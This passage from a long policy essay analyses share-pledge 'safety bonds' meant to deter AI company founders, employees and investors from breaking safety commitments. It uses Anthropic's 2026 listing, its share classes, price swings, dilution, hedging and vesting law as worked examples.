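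Other commitments would cost far more to keep. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If a founder thought that pausing such work would cost the company 60% of its value, even pledging all her shares would deter her from breaking a promise to pause only if the chance of forfeiture were at least 60%. So a bond looks much better suited to commitments that are fairly cheap to keep, such as finishing a set of tests or giving evaluators access, than to a promise to stop competing.

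The condition does not depend on the company's valuation. Pledging a third of a $20 billion stake deters its owner as well as pledging a third of a $200,000 stake, because the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the stake. The percentage gain from a breach may still depend on the company's size. A small developer could perhaps double its value by releasing one model early, while a breach would have to add $220 billion to Anthropic's value to raise it by a fifth.

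Wrong verdicts raise the required pledge slightly, because a founder who keeps her promise may lose her shares too. If the chance of a wrong verdict against her is e, the condition becomes f ≥ u/((1 + u)q − e). When e is 5%, the pledge in the first example rises from 33% to 36%.

The stock market might do some of the punishing. Suppose that when the breach comes to light, the price also falls by a fraction d. The founder then loses on the shares she keeps as well. If f₀ is the pledge she would have needed without the fall, she now needs only

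(f₀ − d) / (1 − d).

In the first example, a 20% fall in the share price cuts the required pledge from a third to a sixth. A fall of a third or more would deter her without any pledge. But a price fall helps only if she still owns the shares when the news breaks and investors dislike the breach. Investors could instead take a skipped pause as a sign that the company means to win, in which case the pledge would have to provide the whole deterrent. A price fall also cannot deter founders in the table's impossible cases, who would take the chance even if they expected to lose everything on discovery.

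### What founders want besides a higher share price

A founder may want to be first to build a very powerful system, or to keep control of it, whatever that does to her wealth. Suppose she values this at a fraction b of her holding, whether or not she later forfeits shares. The condition becomes f ≥ (u + b)/((1 + u)q). With a 20% price rise and an even chance of forfeiture, setting b at 10% raises the required pledge from a third of her holding to half. If b is 40%, she must pledge all of it. For a founder with $20 billion, that b is worth $8 billion, and it's easy to imagine someone giving up that much to be the person who built such a system.

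Belief in the company's mission is a more sympathetic motive, but it causes the same problem. A founder may sincerely think that the world is safer if her company leads than if a less careful rival does. If a commitment threatens that lead, she can break it, forfeit the shares and feel that she has made a large sacrifice to do the right thing. A bond is therefore much weaker against people who have persuaded themselves that the breach is the safe choice than against people who are tempted to put their own gain ahead of safety.

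Money is also a weak temptation and a weak penalty for founders this rich. A founder who loses $1 billion of a $20 billion fortune can still buy almost anything she could buy before, and the extra $4 billion from a 20% price rise would let her buy little that she can't already. Her other motives are ambition, reputation and conviction, and a modest forfeiture does little to offset those.

Larger pledges could deter more than the risk-neutral formula implies. Economists often assume that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. Under this assumption, a holder is deterred if f ≥ 1 − (1 + u)^(−1/q). The pledge required in the first example hardly changes, at 31%. In the example that required an impossible 125%, a pledge of 82% is now enough, because being left with about 35% of her original fortune would hurt her more than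 doubling it would please her. But this assumes that the shares are all her wealth. Each Anthropic co-founder took about $280 million in cash at the listing, and a share pledge would not put that cash at risk.

The founders' plan to give away 80% of their equity weakens the deterrent further. A founder who forfeited up to 80% of her equity could take the whole loss out of her donations and keep as much wealth as she had planned, or more if the breach raised the share price. The forfeiture would then deter her only to the extent that she cares about the causes that would have received the money.

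Other shareholders might also reimburse her for a forfeited stake. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2% of the company. If a breach added $220 billion to Anthropic's value, he would gain around $4 billion and the other shareholders most of the rest. They could easily afford to replace his forfeited stake with a new grant of shares. The bond agreement would have to forbid the company from replacing the stake, either directly or through a generous pay package a year later.

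### Employees as "superstakeholders"

The founders make the decisions but depend on people who could leave. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that these people, rather than ordinary shareholders, are the main threat to an AI company's social mission.

The chapter starts from "amoral drift", Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because he plans to run it less scrupulously. Each small shareholder knows that her decision won't affect the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the costly commitments themselves. The usual remedies take power away from shareholders, which is roughly what OpenAI did with its nonprofit board and Anthropic with its trust.

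According to the chapter, this was a defence against the wrong people. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, and young companies cannot pay for either entirely in cash, so they pay partly in equity. A salaried employee mostly wants the company to survive, but one with a large equity stake can gain so much from success that she may favour risky strategies. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, she can also damage the company by leaving. The chapter calls employees and suppliers with such stakes "superstakeholders". Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about motives, and loyalty to Altman or anger at the board might explain much of what the staff did.

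If the argument is right, a bond that covered only founders would leave out people who can push a company towards a breach. The chapter considers performance share units, which are close to an employee pledge. They deliver more or fewer shares, typically after three years, depending on whether the company has met its targets, and a company could tie them to safety goals. The chapter objects that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great power over everyone's pay. A trigger based on a specific action would reduce this problem. The other objection, which applies fully to a bond, is that a researcher whose work contributes to a danger ten years from now will not worry about shares she receives in three, and recruits would not accept a ten-year wait for their shares.

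It is also hard to justify taking shares from thousands of people for a decision that a few made. Most of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees have no say over whether a model is released, and many would not know that a test had been skipped. With this many employees, a collective penalty seems unlikely to make people watch one another, which is the usual defence of such penalties.

Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and has pledged half. A breach would raise the share price by 20% and has an even chance of leading to forfeiture of the pledged shares, so it would leave her with $9 million on average. This gives her a reason to object beforehand, but an objection that lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point is worth only $10,000 to her, which is little compared with the risk of annoying her managers. Once the breach has happened, her shares are worth $12 million.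 She would keep $9 million on average if she stayed quiet and $6 million if she reported the breach and made forfeiture certain, so reporting would cost her an average of $3 million.

Exempting anyone who reports a breach would reverse this, since she would then keep the full $12 million. That incentive is strong, possibly too strong, because it might also encourage employees to report breaches they only suspect. The exemption also would not reduce the cost to staff at companies that behave well. Given the 19% chance of a false finding over four years mentioned earlier, this employee's expected loss would be more than $900,000 even if her company never broke its promise. She would want higher pay to compensate, or would go to a competitor that asked for no pledge. According to the chapter, employees who doubt the dangers of AI are likely to make that choice.

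A better version would ask for pledges only from employees who sign off on tests, training runs or releases. They can prevent a breach by refusing to sign, and few of them could honestly say they hadn't known about it.

### Investors who can press management

Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies in the hope that one or two will succeed hugely, can influence management without a majority of the votes. They often have board seats, and they provide money in stages, so a founder who is running out of cash has to listen to whoever might supply more. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) shows why this influence matters even if the people in formal control care only about the public good.

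In his example, a safety feature would add 10 to a product's net value to society. The investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, well-meaning managers would rather close the company, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. If it is worth 5 without the feature, they release it, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the 10 the feature would have added.

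A founder's pledge would not solve this, because she would still have to choose between forfeiting her shares and watching the company fail. A pledge from the investor would make the threat risky for him, since he would lose part of his stake if the company gave in and someone found out. But venture funds expect most of their investments to do badly. Forfeiting shares in a failed company costs them almost nothing, and in the rare success, the gain from cutting corners may be very large. The *Amoral Drift* chapter notes that OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. If a breach had caused all of a rise like that, which is an extreme assumption, even a pledge of the investor's full stake would have worked only if the chance of forfeiture was at least 64%.

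Staged funding also gives investors less influence over Anthropic now. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and an accompanying private share sale. Its public shareholders are too scattered to put much pressure on a release decision, and nobody could ask each of them to deposit shares.

Another of the chapter's proposals could still reach them. "Flexible low yield paper" is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission. If the conversion gave the lenders a tenth of the company, the founders, employees, funds, cloud companies and every other existing shareholder would lose a tenth of their stake, as if they had forfeited it to an outsider, without anyone having to deposit anything. The chapter's concern is that too few investors would lend to a private company on such terms. A listed company could at least offer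 the debt to the public, but Anthropic has so much cash that it has little need to borrow cheaply.

### Investors who also sell computing power

Amazon and Google are the hardest shareholders to deter with a pledge, because they make money from Anthropic in so many other ways. Weiss makes a similar argument about profit caps. OpenAI used to cap investors' returns, at up to a hundred times their investment for some, partly to keep them from pushing for profit at the expense of safety. Weiss argues that such a cap can affect only investors who care mainly about the return on their shares, but corporate investors often want early access to technology, or customers for their own products. In a survey he cites of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial aims ahead of strategic ones. Yet deals that included corporate investors accounted for almost 90% of the money invested in generative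 AI start-ups in 2023.

The other channels are large at Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by 2033. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. A pledge of Amazon's shares would not cover its whole financial stake, because Amazon also holds notes that could convert into shares worth roughly another $128 billion at the offer price.

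If Google expected a breach to bring it an extra $15 billion of profit from computing and cloud sales, about a tenth of its $147 billion stake, the required pledge would rise from a third to a half, just as it does when a founder wants to be first. But not all of the other channels give the two companies a reason to want a breach. Anthropic must pay its minimum commitments "regardless of actual usage", so they would receive that money even during a pause, if Anthropic could still afford it. Both also sell rival models and might be happy to see Anthropic slow down.

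Weiss's second objection to profit caps is that they can turn investors against safety measures that would pay for themselves. He imagines a start-up worth $100 million with two equal owners, Romeo and Juliette. A safety feature has an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so Juliette expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. Romeo's payout is capped at $50 million. He would get $50 million if the feature succeeds and $45 million if it doesn't, so he expects to lose $2.5 million and opposes it. He would be indifferent to the feature if the cap were far lower, and the cap wouldn't affect him if it were far higher.

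A pledge avoids this problem. If Romeo had pledged a third of his shares instead of accepting a cap, he would keep the full upside as long as the company honoured its commitment, and he would vote with Juliette. Weiss's argument about risk is therefore a reason to prefer pledges to caps. His argument about other channels counts against both when the investor is also a supplier.

Cloud companies may be more useful to a bond as witnesses than as pledgers. They run the machines, so they can probably tell when Anthropic starts an unusually large training run, and their evidence could raise q for everyone else. If they pledged shares themselves, they would have a reason not to report what they saw.

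### Who could stop a breach at Anthropic

Pledges make most sense for people who can prevent a breach, but Anthropic's ownership makes these people hard to reach with a pledge. Its October filing created five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
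|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One vote a share, 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

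The special voting rights all belong to classes with no financial value, so an ordinary bond would have nothing to take from those classes. Amazon and Google have $300 billion to lose but no general vote. The trustees elect four of the seven directors but are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company, so they have nothing to pledge.

The founders' share elects the other three directors. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, and if they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A single founder who objected to a breach therefore could not block it by voting, but she would still forfeit her shares along with the rest.

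Employees have some influence over a seventh seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that when the trust appoints one designated director, or removes that director without cause, a committee of the board can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some issues. If the staff sided with the founders over that seat, together they would have chosen four of the seven directors. This power is real, but employees exercise it through elections, which are far too slow to stop a particular release.

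For day-to-day decisions, Sharma reports that the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. But the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier as saying that he has seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases.

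The board could in principle replace a chief executive who ignored it, but a vacancy has complicated this. In October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so the trust's directors had only three of the six votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

Outside shareholders have little chance of forcing the trust to act. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10% of the eligible voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google's non-voting shares would presumably not count. Before these terms were public, the *Amoral Drift* chapter argued that shareholders were unlikely ever to sue trustees for being too lax, since lax trustees are good for profits. A pledge would give shareholders a reason to sue, but the ones with the largest stakes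 probably couldn't do so.

This suggests that the pledgors should be Dario Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and any other executive whose approval a release needs. The other six co-founders could pledge a smaller fraction, since they can put pressure on Amodei but do not make the decision. A bond might put power at stake as well as money. The founders' voting share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them are members of the company that holds it. A bond could require a founder responsible for a breach to give up her membership, which would probably matter more than losing $2 billion to someone who cares about control. However, control would eventually pass to the trust, which Mowshowitz thinks looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

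Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors, so it has the power to prevent a breach and a great deal to pledge. But its shares are meant to fund charitable work, and if it forfeited them, the people that work would have helped would bear the loss.

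## Price swings, dilution and hedging

A four-year bond has to work despite large changes in the share price. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose nearly sixteenfold in less than fifteen months. The company announced a funding round valuing it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the next at $183 billion in September (Anthropic, 2025). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a round at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced one at $965 billion in May.

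Anthropic's share price swung within days of its listing. The offer price was $83. The shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at $81.91 on 24 November (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic大跌6.5% 上市后首次跌破IPO发行价*). They touched $73.85 that week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price, at about $120 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

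Much of this movement had no obvious connection to Anthropic's conduct. 凤凰网 reports that on 23 November other AI stocks soared after Nvidia reappointed its chief executive, but Anthropic's fell 1.4% because investors bought the others instead. The cause of the next day's fall was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

### A fixed number of shares or a fixed sum

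A founder could pledge either a fixed number of shares or enough shares to be worth a fixed sum. The table shows how the price swings would have changed the value of a founder's 237 million shares, and how many of them she would have had to pledge for a $5 billion bond.

| Moment | Price | Value of 237 million shares | Shares needed for $5 billion | Part of her holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $19.7 billion | 60.2 million | 25% |
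| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $26.4 billion | 44.8 million | 19% |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $19.4 billion | 61.0 million | 26% |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $25.2 billion | 47.0 million | 20% |
| 4 December | about $120 | $28.5 billion | 41.5 million | 18% |

A fixed number of shares is usually a better deterrent than a fixed sum of money. For a founder who cares about the share price, deterrence depends on the fraction of her holding at stake. The fixed number keeps that fraction the same when the price moves, while a fixed sum becomes a smaller fraction as the price rises.

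Over a longer period, a rising share price could make a bond fixed in dollars almost useless as a deterrent. Suppose a founder had a $1 billion stake in Anthropic in March 2025 and promised to keep $250 million of it in escrow. If a breach had an even chance of leading to forfeiture, the bond would have deterred breaches that raised the share price by up to 14%. By May 2026 her stake would have been worth about $12.5 billion, having grown less than the company's valuation because each funding round adds new shares. The $250 million would then have been 2% of her holding, enough to deter only breaches that raised the price by 1% or less.

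Pledging a fixed number of shares works less well when the price falls and the founder's reason to cheat isn't financial. Suppose being first to build a very powerful system is worth $1 billion to her, and she has pledged 60 million shares and sees an even chance of forfeiting them if she breaks her promise. At $83 a share, she expects a breach to cost her about $2.5 billion, so she keeps her promise. Below about $33, the expected cost is less than $1 billion, so she breaks it. A company whose shares have fallen by 60% is probably also losing to its rivals, so the bond would weaken as the temptation to cheat grew.

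The founder could combine the two designs by pledging 60 million shares and promising to add more if they are ever worth less than $3 billion. This floor would have no effect while the price stayed above $50. At $33, she would need about 91 million shares in escrow. If the price rose, she would get no shares back early, so the bond's value would grow with the company's.

### Top-ups, discounts and forced sales

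Lenders who take shares as collateral face the same problem and demand top-ups, which are extra deposits that restore the collateral to an agreed value. A founder who had posted a $5 billion bond at the first trade would have deposited 44.8 million shares. At the close on 24 November, those shares were worth $3.7 billion, so she would have owed another 16.2 million shares. Ten days later, she could have asked for 19.5 million back.

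That is a lot of transfers for an arrangement meant to run for years with little intervention. The founder was also under a lock-up, so she might have needed the underwriters' permission for each deposit. Valuing the shares at their average price over, say, 90 days would avoid most of these transfers. A price rise alone should also not be enough for the agent to return shares, since a founder could sell them at the peak and then have too few left to top up the bond after a fall.

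Lenders also count shares at less than their market price. With a discount of h, a price of P and a required value of V, the borrower must deposit

V / (P × (1 − h))

shares. At $83 and with a 30% discount, a $5 billion bond takes 86 million shares instead of 60.2 million, and the price can fall by 30% before the founder owes a top-up.

Even a large discount might not have been enough for Anthropic. A founder who posted her bond at the first trade, at a one-third discount, would have deposited 67.3 million shares. At that month's low of $73.85, these were worth $4.97 billion, so she would have been about $33 million short within days. Cerebras, a newly listed AI chipmaker, fell further but over a longer period. According to AllMind, it closed at $311.07 on its first day in May 2026 and at $184.52 on 2 September, a fall of 41%.

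If a borrower can't top up the collateral, the lender sells the shares. In October 2008 Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of the gas producer Chesapeake Energy, lost nearly all his shares in the company this way after borrowing against them. A lender has to sell to recover its money, but a safety bond involves no loan, so the agent has no reason to sell when the price falls. If the founder runs out of shares, the agreement could let her deposit cash or extend the time her existing shares stay in escrow, rather than treat the missed top-up as a breach and penalise her for a bad market.

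Large sales would still happen after a forfeiture. If all seven co-founders had forfeited $5 billion bonds on 24 November, the victims' fund would have received 427 million shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, which was exceptionally busy. The fund would have to sell over weeks or months to avoid pushing down the price, which would expose it to further falls.

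No discount could make the bond a dependable source of compensation, because the breach itself may destroy the value of the shares. Suppose a skipped test leads to a serious accident, and the price falls by 90% before the founder forfeits her 24 million shares. The victims' fund receives $200 million instead of $2 billion. The founder loses $2 billion on those shares, but $1.8 billion of that comes from the fall in price, which she would have suffered even without the bond. So the bond can deter a breach while the shares are still valuable, but victims would need insurance or another source of money.

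### Valuing a private company's shares

A fixed sum is harder to apply before a company lists, because its shares have no daily price. The simplest substitute is the price in the latest funding round, but this can be badly out of date. From September 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic's valuation from its latest round was $183 billion, and the next round more than doubled it. Just before the new round, a founder with a fixed-sum bond would have had about twice as many shares in escrow as she needed. An outdated price is more dangerous when it is too high, because the founders' shares then count for more than they are worth. This can happen when a company is in trouble, since it may put off raising money to avoid revealing a lower price.

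A funding round usually sets the price of preferred shares, whose owners get their money back first if the company fails. Founders mostly hold ordinary shares, which lack this protection and are worth less.

Trades between investors might give a more recent price, but Anthropic allowed few of them. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) quotes the company's warning, which named eight trading platforms, that any transfer of its stock without board approval "is void". One of those platforms, Forge Global, showed no current price for the shares, only the $965 billion valuation from the last round. BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* describes prices on such platforms that implied valuations from $380 billion to $965 billion, depending on which funding round was used as the starting point. A $5 billion bond would have needed two and a half times as many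 shares at the bottom of that range as at the top.

Large investors publish their own valuations, but these may only repeat the price from the latest funding round. AllMind reports that Amazon added about $50.5 billion to the recorded value of its Anthropic stock in the second quarter of 2026 to reflect prices in Anthropic's funding rounds. American start-ups that grant stock options tend to commission an independent appraisal at least once a year for tax purposes. An appraiser could also value the equity in a bond, though the escrow agent should choose the appraiser, since the founder would gain from a high valuation.

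Pledging a fixed number of shares avoids nearly all of this, because the agent only has to count them. If the agreement includes a floor, an appraisal once a year and after each funding round should be enough.

### What new shares do to a pledge

When a company raises money by selling new shares, its existing holders own a smaller percentage of it. This dilution weakens a bond less than it seems to. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, and its founder has pledged 10 million of them. The company then sells 25 million new shares.

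At the fair price of $10, the sale brings in $250 million. The company is now worth $1.25 billion and has 125 million shares, so each is still worth $10. The pledge has fallen from 10% of the company to 8%, but it remains worth $100 million. At half the fair price, the sale brings in only $125 million. The company is worth $1.125 billion, each share is worth $9, and the pledge has lost 10% of its value. In general, if a company with N shares sells n more at a fraction k of their fair value, each old share loses

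n(1 − k) / (N + n)

of its value. With k at one half, this is 25 × 0.5 / 125, or 10%.

Anthropic's recent funding rounds appear to have caused mostly harmless dilution. The company sold new investors about 7.1% of its equity in September 2025, 7.9% in February 2026 and 6.7% in May 2026. Assuming no other dilution, someone who owned 1% after the March 2025 round would have had about 0.8% after these sales, but the value of that stake would have risen from $615 million to $7.7 billion.

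The fair price at the listing is hard to determine. Anthropic (2026) reports selling 1.103 billion new shares to the public and 313 million to a group of other companies, all at $83. These make up about 10.6% of the 13.4 billion shares that MarketWatch counts after the offering. If the first trade at $111.50 reflected the true value, Anthropic sold too cheaply and cost existing holders about $3.38 a share, or 2.9%. A founder with 24 million pledged shares would have lost $81 million. If the true value was closer to $81.91, the buyers slightly overpaid and the existing holders gained.

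A pledge written as a percentage of the company would also depend on how many shares the company has, and published figures imply different counts. 凤凰网 put the company's market value on 24 November at about $1.5 trillion, while *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reported that it fell briefly below $1 trillion that day. The lower figure is based on the day's lowest price, $75.61, but that explains little of the gap. Dividing each value by its share price gives about 18.3 billion shares in the first case and 13.2 billion in the second. The larger count presumably includes shares that the company will issue when employees use their options and lenders convert their notes. A founder's 24 million shares are 0.18% of the company on the smaller count and 0.13% on the larger, so it's easier to write the pledge as a number of shares.

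The more serious problem is that the new shares are usually not pledged. In the example, suppose that a breach would raise the share price from $10 to $12. Before the sale, shareholders as a group would gain $200 million from the breach. After the sale, they would gain $250 million, of which $50 million would go to new shareholders who had pledged nothing. With an even chance of forfeiture, the founder would expect to lose $60 million of pledged shares. The new shareholders could almost compensate the founder for that loss out of their gain, and after another sale of the same size they could do so easily.

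New share grants to the founder can also weaken the pledge. If she owns 30 million shares and has pledged a third of them, an even chance of forfeiture deters her from breaches that would raise the share price by up to 20%. If the company then grants her another 10 million, the pledge covers only a quarter of her shares and deters breaches that would raise the price by up to 14%. The agreement should therefore require her to put a third of every new award into escrow.

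The company could write a similar condition into the awards of employees who approve releases. It could also do this with investors it picks individually, though not with people who buy its shares on the Nasdaq. At the listing, Anthropic privately sold 313 million shares to Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Each signed a contract, so Anthropic could have asked each to pledge part of what it bought. Several of these companies also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, which would limit what such a pledge could achieve.

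### Selling before the bond takes hold

A founder cannot forfeit shares they have already sold. Shareholders in a private company mostly have to wait for a tender offer to sell their shares, an organised sale in which the company decides who may take part and how much they may sell. OpenAI's control over its tender offers became part of its 2024 dispute with former employees. A bond agreement would have to keep the pledged shares out of any tender offer, or require the founder to leave the proceeds in escrow.

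A listing offers a much larger exit. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering letting existing shareholders sell in the offering, with longer lock-ups than usual afterwards. Only the seven co-founders seem to have sold. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to exactly the 23,648,646 shares that Anthropic reports existing holders selling. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares, so the sale hardly affected what he could pledge. The $280 million each founder received in cash is safe from falls in the share price, whereas each founder's remaining shares lost about $7 billion on paper between the first trade and the close on 24 November.

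Further sales will depend on the lock-ups, which Anthropic is lifting in stages. MarketWatch gives the timetable from the prospectus:

| When holders may sell | Shares released |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| After the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

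More shares unlock after each later set of results. Employees and consultants could sell a tenth of their locked-up shares immediately and can sell another 35% after the 2026 results, Novaknown reports. The founders can sell 29% of theirs from around mid-May 2027. That is about 69 million shares each, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price.

A founder who sells unpledged shares may strengthen the bond. If she has pledged 24 million of her 237 million shares, a 50% chance of forfeiting them deters breaches that would raise the share price by up to 5.3%. After she sells 69 million unpledged shares, she gains less from a price rise but would lose just as much through forfeiture, so the bond deters breaches that would raise the price by up to 7.7%. If she sold everything outside escrow, it would deter even a breach that doubled the price. This holds only if she values every dollar equally, which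 a founder with some $18 billion in cash might not.

If the agreement set the bond at "a tenth of her shares" and measured the tenth at the time of forfeiture, selling 29% of her holding would shrink the pledge from about 24 million shares to 17 million. This is another reason to fix the number of pledged shares at the start.

Like a bond, a lock-up stops people selling, but it ends on a set date whatever the company has done. A lock-up also makes a bond easier to ask for, since founders give up little by depositing shares they can't sell anyway. The months before May 2027 would be a good time to ask Anthropic's founders to post one, provided the underwriters consent. Employees will be free to sell a large part of their shares sooner, so a bond that included them would have to be posted before then.

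### Hedges

A founder can also keep her shares and pay somebody else to take the risk that their price falls. The usual tool is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price until a set date. Exchanges introduced options on Anthropic's shares on 23 November, the shares' third day of trading (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). Traders had traded almost 500,000 contracts by noon the next day, Inquisitr reports. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so a founder would need 240,000 contracts to protect 24 million shares. That is too many to buy quietly on an exchange, but a bank could sell her the same protection privately.

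A hedge would cancel the bond only in some cases, and would weaken it most in the worst disasters. Forfeiture takes the shares themselves, while a put pays only when their price falls. Suppose the founder owns puts that let her sell 24 million shares at $83, leaving aside what she paid for them. If she forfeits her pledged shares and the price stays at $83, the puts pay nothing and she loses the shares' full value of about $2 billion. If the price falls by 20%, the puts pay her about $400 million. If the company collapses and the shares become worthless, they pay her almost the whole $2 billion, so the breach costs her almost nothing on the pledged shares.

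A hedge on her other shares can increase the pledge she needs, but it can also reduce her gain from a breach. A 20% fall in the price when a breach comes to light can halve the required pledge, because she loses money on the shares she keeps. Puts on those shares would remove that loss, so she would again have to pledge the full amount. Executives often pay for puts by selling call options, which give the buyer any gain above a set price. This combination, called a collar, also removes part of the reward for a breach. If her collar capped gains at 10%, a breach that raised the price by 20% would earn her only 10% on the shares it covered.

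American law doesn't prevent most of this. It bars directors and senior officers from selling short, which means selling shares they don't own in the hope of buying them more cheaply later, but it lets them buy puts on shares they do own. Listed companies may allow hedging, though many forbid it for their executives, and they must disclose whether they allow it. Anthropic will have to describe its rules when it first asks public shareholders to elect directors. Officers and directors must also report their trades, and Novaknown counts eight such people at Anthropic. A co-founder with neither role could generally hedge without telling the public.

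The bond agreement should therefore itself forbid puts, collars and similar trades on the pledged shares, and require the founder to tell the arbitrator about any such trades on her other shares. It should also forbid any contract that pays her when she forfeits, such as an insurance policy, since this could cancel the penalty even if the share price never moved. A bet on forfeiture in a prediction market would do the same on a small scale, but these markets are far too small to cover a $2 billion bond. By AllMind's figures, all the trading on when Anthropic would list had come to about $2.3 million by early September.

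### Loans against the same shares

Borrowing lets a founder take cash out of her shares without selling them. Suppose she has already borrowed $1 billion against the 24 million shares she now wants to pledge, and the lender can take only the shares if she doesn't repay. If she forfeits them, the lender takes its $1 billion first and the victims' fund receives the other $1 billion. She keeps the cash she borrowed, so the forfeiture costs her $1 billion instead of the shares' full $2 billion value. If she had to repay the loan from her other wealth, she would bear the full loss, but the lender would still have a claim on the shares ahead of the fund.

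Before taking control of the shares, the escrow agent can check whether they are already collateral for a loan. Later loans are less of a worry, because few lenders would accept collateral that could be forfeited to somebody else after a breach.

Loans against her remaining shares are harder to object to, but they could make her more likely to break the commitment. Suppose she borrows $5 billion against 120 million unpledged shares worth about $10 billion, and the lender can demand more collateral if the debt exceeds 70% of their value. The debt would pass that limit if the share price fell from $83 to below about $60. If she expects a pause in training to lower the price by 30%, she would expect to face that demand if she kept her promise. She might have to sell shares just after they had fallen, which could lower the price further and reduce the value of the shares in escrow.

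Many companies forbid such loans and others restrict them, mainly to avoid forced sales by their executives. Tesla allows them but has capped its executives' borrowing at 25% of the value of the shares they pledge. Under that cap, the founder could borrow only $2.5 billion against her 120 million shares, and the share price would have to fall to about $30 before the lender could demand more collateral. Companies must disclose how many shares their directors and top executives have pledged for loans, but outsiders may not learn the share price at which a lender can demand more collateral. A founder who posts a bond should give the arbitrator that price, because it shows how far the shares can fall before she must add collateral.

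## Vesting, forfeiture and clawback in law

A founder who owns her shares outright has to sign a new agreement to put them at risk. For employees, a company can write a safety condition into a stock award before it is earned. How easily the company can take the shares depends on whether they have vested, and whether the employee has received them, by the time a breach is discovered.

### Three stages of recovery

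Suppose a company grants 48,000 restricted stock units to an engineer who signs off on model releases. They vest at 1,000 a month over four years. The share price stays at $100, so the grant is worth $4.8 million. Under the award agreement, she loses the grant if she approves a release without the required tests. She does this in month 30, when 30,000 units have vested and 18,000 have not.

The unvested units are the easiest to take. The company notifies the engineer and deletes the units from its records. She has never held the shares, so she has to sue if she thinks the decision is wrong. The award agreement must name the breach as a ground for cancellation, though. Otherwise the company would have to dismiss her, since dismissal normally cancels whatever has not vested. The company can also do nothing. If it wanted the release badly enough to skip the tests, it is unlikely to punish her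 for approving it, so the agreement should oblige it to follow an arbitrator's ruling.

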